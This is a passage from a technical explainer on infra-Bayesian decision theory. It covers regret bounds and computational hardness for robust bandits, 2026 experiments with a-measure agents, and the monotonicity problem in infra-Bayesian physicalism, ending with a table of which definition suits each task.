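This target is less demanding than the usual ones. In a stochastic bandit, each arm has one fixed reward distribution, and the agent must do nearly as well as the arm with the highest average reward. In an adversarial bandit, rewards can change arbitrarily, and the agent must do nearly as well as the best single arm in hindsight. With infinitely many arms, the agent can meet the adversarial target only if rewards depend on the arm in some regular way. Kosoy requires only the credal sets to vary regularly with the arm, so Murphy's choices within them can vary irregularly.

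In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent sets a city's traffic lights and tries to minimise total waiting time. Residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. The expected number of trips on the third road and the expected total for the beach and cinema together are both unknown constants. How residents divide their trips between the beach and the cinema can change daily for any reason, including the light settings.

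If a light is red for r seconds and green for g, a driver who arrives at a random moment waits r²/(2(r + g)) seconds on average. In this example, both crossings have a 60-second cycle, with 0.6 units of traffic from the neighbourhood and 0.2 on the third road.

| Green for residents: beach, cinema | Total wait if all go to the beach | Total wait if all go to the cinema |
|---|---|---|
| 40 s, 20 s | 5.3 | 11.3 |
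| 30 s, 30 s | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 36 s, 36 s | 7.2 | 7.2 |

Equal settings at the two crossings protect against any division of trips. The best equal setting depends on the two constants, so the agent must learn them but doesn't need to predict where people will go.

For hypotheses with this linear structure, Kosoy proves that an algorithm keeps regret to Õ(√N), or at most a constant times √N, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average regret per round therefore goes to zero. The algorithm extends the standard upper confidence bound (UCB) method. It chooses actions using an optimistic guess about which hypothesis is true and a worst-case assumption about what Murphy will do under that hypothesis. In some problems where the best arm is clearly better than the others, regret grows only logarithmically.

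Linear structure here means that each credal set consists of the distributions whose expected outcome satisfies certain equations. Inequalities are enough to define a credal set but can make learning impractical. Let the arms and an unknown θ be vectors of length 1 with d coordinates, and suppose arm x guarantees an expected reward of at least θ·x, the sum of the products of their coordinates. The best arm is θ itself, which guarantees 1. Murphy can give a reward of exactly ½ on every arm that guarantees less than ½. All those arms then look alike, and the agent learns almost nothing about θ until it tries an arm within 60 degrees of it. With 100 coordinates, fewer than one arm in a million is that close. If the expected reward were exactly θ·x, the agent could learn every coordinate of θ by trying 100 well-chosen arms, each often enough to average out the noise.

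An equation about the reward alone either fixes the expected reward or doesn't constrain it at all. To constrain it only partly, a hypothesis needs outcomes that include more detail, such as the number of trips on each road.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends this work to a wider class of problems, including reinforcement learning with a finite number of states. Its hypotheses still map actions to credal sets over outcomes. The key quantity in the analysis is the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how much regret a learner may have to accept from hypotheses it can't yet tell apart from its current estimate. The learner picks probabilities for its actions, and an opponent then picks weights on hypotheses to maximize regret. The opponent must keep the hypotheses' average squared distance from the estimate at or below ε².

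The limit is called "fuzzy" because a hypothesis at a squared distance of 2ε² can still receive a weight of ½, so half of its regret counts. Under an older version with a strict cutoff, none of it would count.

### What a learner can compute

A regret bound doesn't guarantee that an algorithm is practical to run. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a learner that runs in polynomial time with regret of Õ(√T) over T rounds. (The paper uses "robust bandits" for what the thesis called imprecise bandits.) This result requires the set of arms and the set of outcomes to each be a ball, the reward to be linear, and each hypothesis to be a set of linear equations relating the arm to the expected outcome. The solution set of these equations must also not be close to tangent to the outcome ball. No learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors,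 because ordinary stochastic linear bandits are a special case and have that lower bound.

Their simpler algorithm plays one arm for a block of n rounds and averages the outcomes. It keeps an ellipsoid of arm-and-outcome combinations that it regards as possible, and picks the arm with the best worst-case reward within the ellipsoid. After each block there are two cases:

- If the average outcome lies inside the ellipsoid, the agent earned about as much as the best guarantee, with a shortfall of roughly √n over the block.
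- If it lies outside, the block may have gone badly, but the agent enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. This can happen only about log n times.

The total regret is about n log n + T/√n, and choosing n = T^(2/3) makes it roughly T^(2/3). The agent may never identify the true hypothesis, because Murphy may never use some of the outcomes that hypothesis allows, but outcomes that never occur add no regret.

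The better algorithm ends a block as soon as the evidence against the current ellipsoid is strong enough, which lowers the regret to roughly √T. Over a million rounds, this reduces the regret from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Kosoy and Pathak disclose that the AI model GPT-6 Astra made this improvement, working from their notes.

Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for the changed problem would also solve a large family of problems in polynomial time, which nobody has managed to do.

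| Arms | Expected outcomes | Constraints | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Linear | Polynomial time |
| Simplex | Ball | Linear | Polynomial time, treating each corner as a separate arm |
| Ball | Simplex | Linear | NP-hard |
| Polytope | Ball | Linear | NP-hard |
| Ball | Ball | Trilinear | NP-hard |

The distributions on a finite sample space form a simplex, which is a triangle, as in the urn example, or its equivalent in more dimensions. The problem is therefore computationally hard for the most familiar kind of credal set when the arms form a ball. Hardness here is about how the running time grows with the size of the problem, so it doesn't matter with three colours. The problem is also not hard when there are only a few arms, because a standard adversarial algorithm then works.

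In the three hard cases in the table, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is hard. A credal set therefore lets us state a guarantee, but whether an agent can achieve it in practice depends on the structure of the problem.

### Whether the offset mattered in the 2026 experiments

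*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* reports the first tests of agents that store a-measures. Each agent represents its belief as a finite list of corners, and the first stage of the update is linear, so it never adds corners to the list. The agent scores each policy on a fixed list by its lowest value over these corners and picks the policy with the highest score. The paper compares these agents with Bayesian agents, some of which choose the arm with the highest expected reward ("greedy") while others use Thompson sampling, which picks a hypothesis at random from the current belief and acts on it.

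The first experiment checks the program by giving the infra-Bayesian agent a single a-measure. Its results in four ordinary two-armed bandits are exactly the same as a Bayesian agent's.

In the second, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism picks new probabilities every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays arm 2, which guarantees an expected reward of 0.4 a round. Its regret is at most 0.3 a round, while an agent committed to arm 1 can have a regret of 0.5. But each Bayesian agent in this comparison is certain of one corner of the allowed range. As the paper acknowledges, an agent with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2. Always playing arm 2 also doesn't minimize worst-case regret. Playing it with probability 5/8 each round, and arm 1 otherwise, would cap expected regret at 0.1875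 a round but lower the guaranteed expected reward to 0.3625.

The third experiment is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1, and an opaque box holds $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque one. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the opaque box is worth 10α on average and taking both is worth 1 + 10(1 − α), so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chooses correctly on both sides of this threshold, but it knows α and all the payoffs, so it has nothing to learn and no Knightian uncertainty. It succeeds because it compares policies and accounts for how the prediction depends on them, which requires neither a set of distributions nor an offset.

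The fourth experiment does involve learning. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also sometimes causes a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents have a prior for it.

| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for risky | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
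|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Thompson sampling with the wrong prior does about as badly as the greedy agent, with a catastrophe rate of 64.5%. The regrets fit runs of 100 rounds in which the trap has a 1% chance of going off, so each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to the regret on average. So the infra-Bayesian agent pulls the trapped arm once in the median risky run. In the median safe run, it picks the worse arm 99 times out of 100. Its caution helps when the alternative is a badly wrong prior, but when the world is safe, its regret is about 100 times that of an agent with a good prior.

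None of these results shows that the offset can do something a credal set can't. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues did not test an agent that conditions every distribution in a credal set, or their own agent without the offset. In the trap experiment, a credal-set agent would probably have done just as well. Whatever the agent has seen, an arm's expected reward is never above 0.3 in a risky world and never below 0.3 in a safe one. The worst case is therefore always the risky world, and the credal-set agent would act like a Bayesian who is certain the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent's results match those of a Bayesian who is 99% certain of this.

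A better test would resemble the urn bettor's choice after hearing "not yellow", where conditioning every distribution can lead to a different bet than carrying the yellow payoff in the offset. According to the paper, regret still grows linearly with the number of rounds, so its results are not comparable to the √N bounds for credal sets.

### How general the definition needs to be

Kosoy thinks it is unsettled how general the theory's infradistributions need to be, from crisp to fully general. Her results on learning, such as the bandit bounds, point to affine infradistributions, a narrower class than crisp ones because its members are defined by equations. Physicalism seems to work better with the wider cohomogeneous class. In infra-Bayesian logic, cohomogeneous beliefs have the advantage that the "and" of two beliefs varies continuously with them, while affine beliefs might allow efficient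 algorithms. She thinks some synthesis may be possible.

She also doubts that the theory had to generalise credal sets to get a good update rule. She considers such a rule nice to have, but good learning algorithms seem more important to her in practice. Later research supports her. The regret bounds use credal sets over outcomes, and the experiments with a-measures haven't yet shown a benefit from the extra generality. But the hardness results show that affine structure isn't enough for efficient learning.

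### Physicalism and the monotonicity principle

Physicalism gives the clearest reason to use a more general definition than credal sets. A physicalist agent cares about which computations the universe runs, including the ones that make up people's experiences. Its beliefs are ultracontributions, whose measures can have a total mass below 1. The bridge transform takes a joint belief about physics and the results of computations, and determines which computations the universe might be running.

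An ordinary probability distribution makes this procedure useless. Roughly, the universe runs a computation if its physical state depends on the result. The agent can't test for this dependence unless it leaves the result open, and with a single distribution the transform implies that nearly every program is always running.

The original bridge transform has an awkward consequence called the monotonicity principle: an agent's loss must never increase when the universe runs more computations. Suppose an agent cares only about the experiences of seeing a red room and seeing a green room. Having neither experience must be at least as bad as having one, which must be at least as bad as having both. The principle also implies that the end of the universe is always the worst outcome, and that no additional world can be bad on balance, whatever happens in it. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian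 Physicalism*, Kosoy called the apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory and said that every solution she knew required accepting something strange.

David Matolcsi argues in *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity* that the problem extends beyond physicalism. He assumes that torturing many perfect copies of a person is less bad than the number of copies would suggest. An infra-Bayesian agent would then accept a deal in which it creates and tortures a person, and a child gets an ice cream. The agent expects the worst of everything it hasn't observed, so it assumes that vast numbers of copies of this person are already suffering out of sight, and that one more adds almost nothing to the badness. If the badness grows as the square root of the number of copies, for example, the first copy adds 1, but a copy added to a million others adds only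 0.0005. The agent doesn't assume any hidden ice creams, because those would be good, so the child's ice cream counts in full and outweighs the added torture.

A reply below the post points out that this follows only if the agent's Knightian uncertainty allows for anything being simulated somewhere. If its belief rules out the hidden copies, the torture counts in full too. Physicalism allows for such copies because allowing for them gives hypotheses convenient mathematical properties when the agent adopts a more detailed description of the world. Nobody knows yet whether learning requires those properties.

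Matolcsi's argument depends on the worst-case rule, a very wide belief and the assumption about copies, not on the choice between credal sets and a-measures. It uses no scales or offsets, and it works equally well for a credal set that contains every distribution over what the agent hasn't seen. Matolcsi's comparison with an ordinary Bayesian shows the effect of the worst-case rule, because a Bayesian who sees no reason to expect more hidden torture than hidden ice cream would refuse the deal.

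Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives further evidence that ultracontributions do not force the monotonicity principle, because it keeps them and removes the principle. The original transform always includes the possibility that every computation is running. Ogren's "conservative" version starts only from possibilities that assume no more computation than the agent's belief requires. Suppose the agent loses 1 if a certain harmful program runs, and can decide whether to run it. Under the original transform, the worst-case loss is 1 whatever the agent does, because the program might be running anyway. Under the conservative one, if nothing else requires the program to run, the worst-case loss is 0 when the agent does not run it, so the agent has a reason not to. Someone who dislikes monotonicity would therefore need to change the transform or narrow the belief,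 since switching to another of the three definitions would not help.

### A default for each task

| Task | Definition to use | Reason | Sign that it was the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a belief | Credal set | Each thing the agent knows becomes a constraint on the distributions | Halving every payoff should change how the agent ranks its options, which no credal set allows under the worst-case rule |
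| Compute a value | Lower expectation | One formula, or a check of the corners, gives the worst case of any bet | New constraints keep arriving, so the formula needs reworking each time and it is easier to go back to the set |
| Update mid-course | Infradistribution, stored as a-measures | The offset carries the payoffs from outcomes that the evidence has ruled out, so the agent keeps to its plan | Nobody can say what the off-event payoff g is, or people want to read the updated values as probabilities |
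| Plan a policy in advance | A credal set for each policy, as in a crisp causal law | The agent compares whole policies by its original belief and never updates | There are too many policies to compare, so the agent has to work through situations one at a time |
| Prove a regret bound | Credal sets defined by linear equations | The √N bounds for linear bandits rely on this structure | The hypotheses are really inequalities, or the guaranteed value is so low that having no regret means little |
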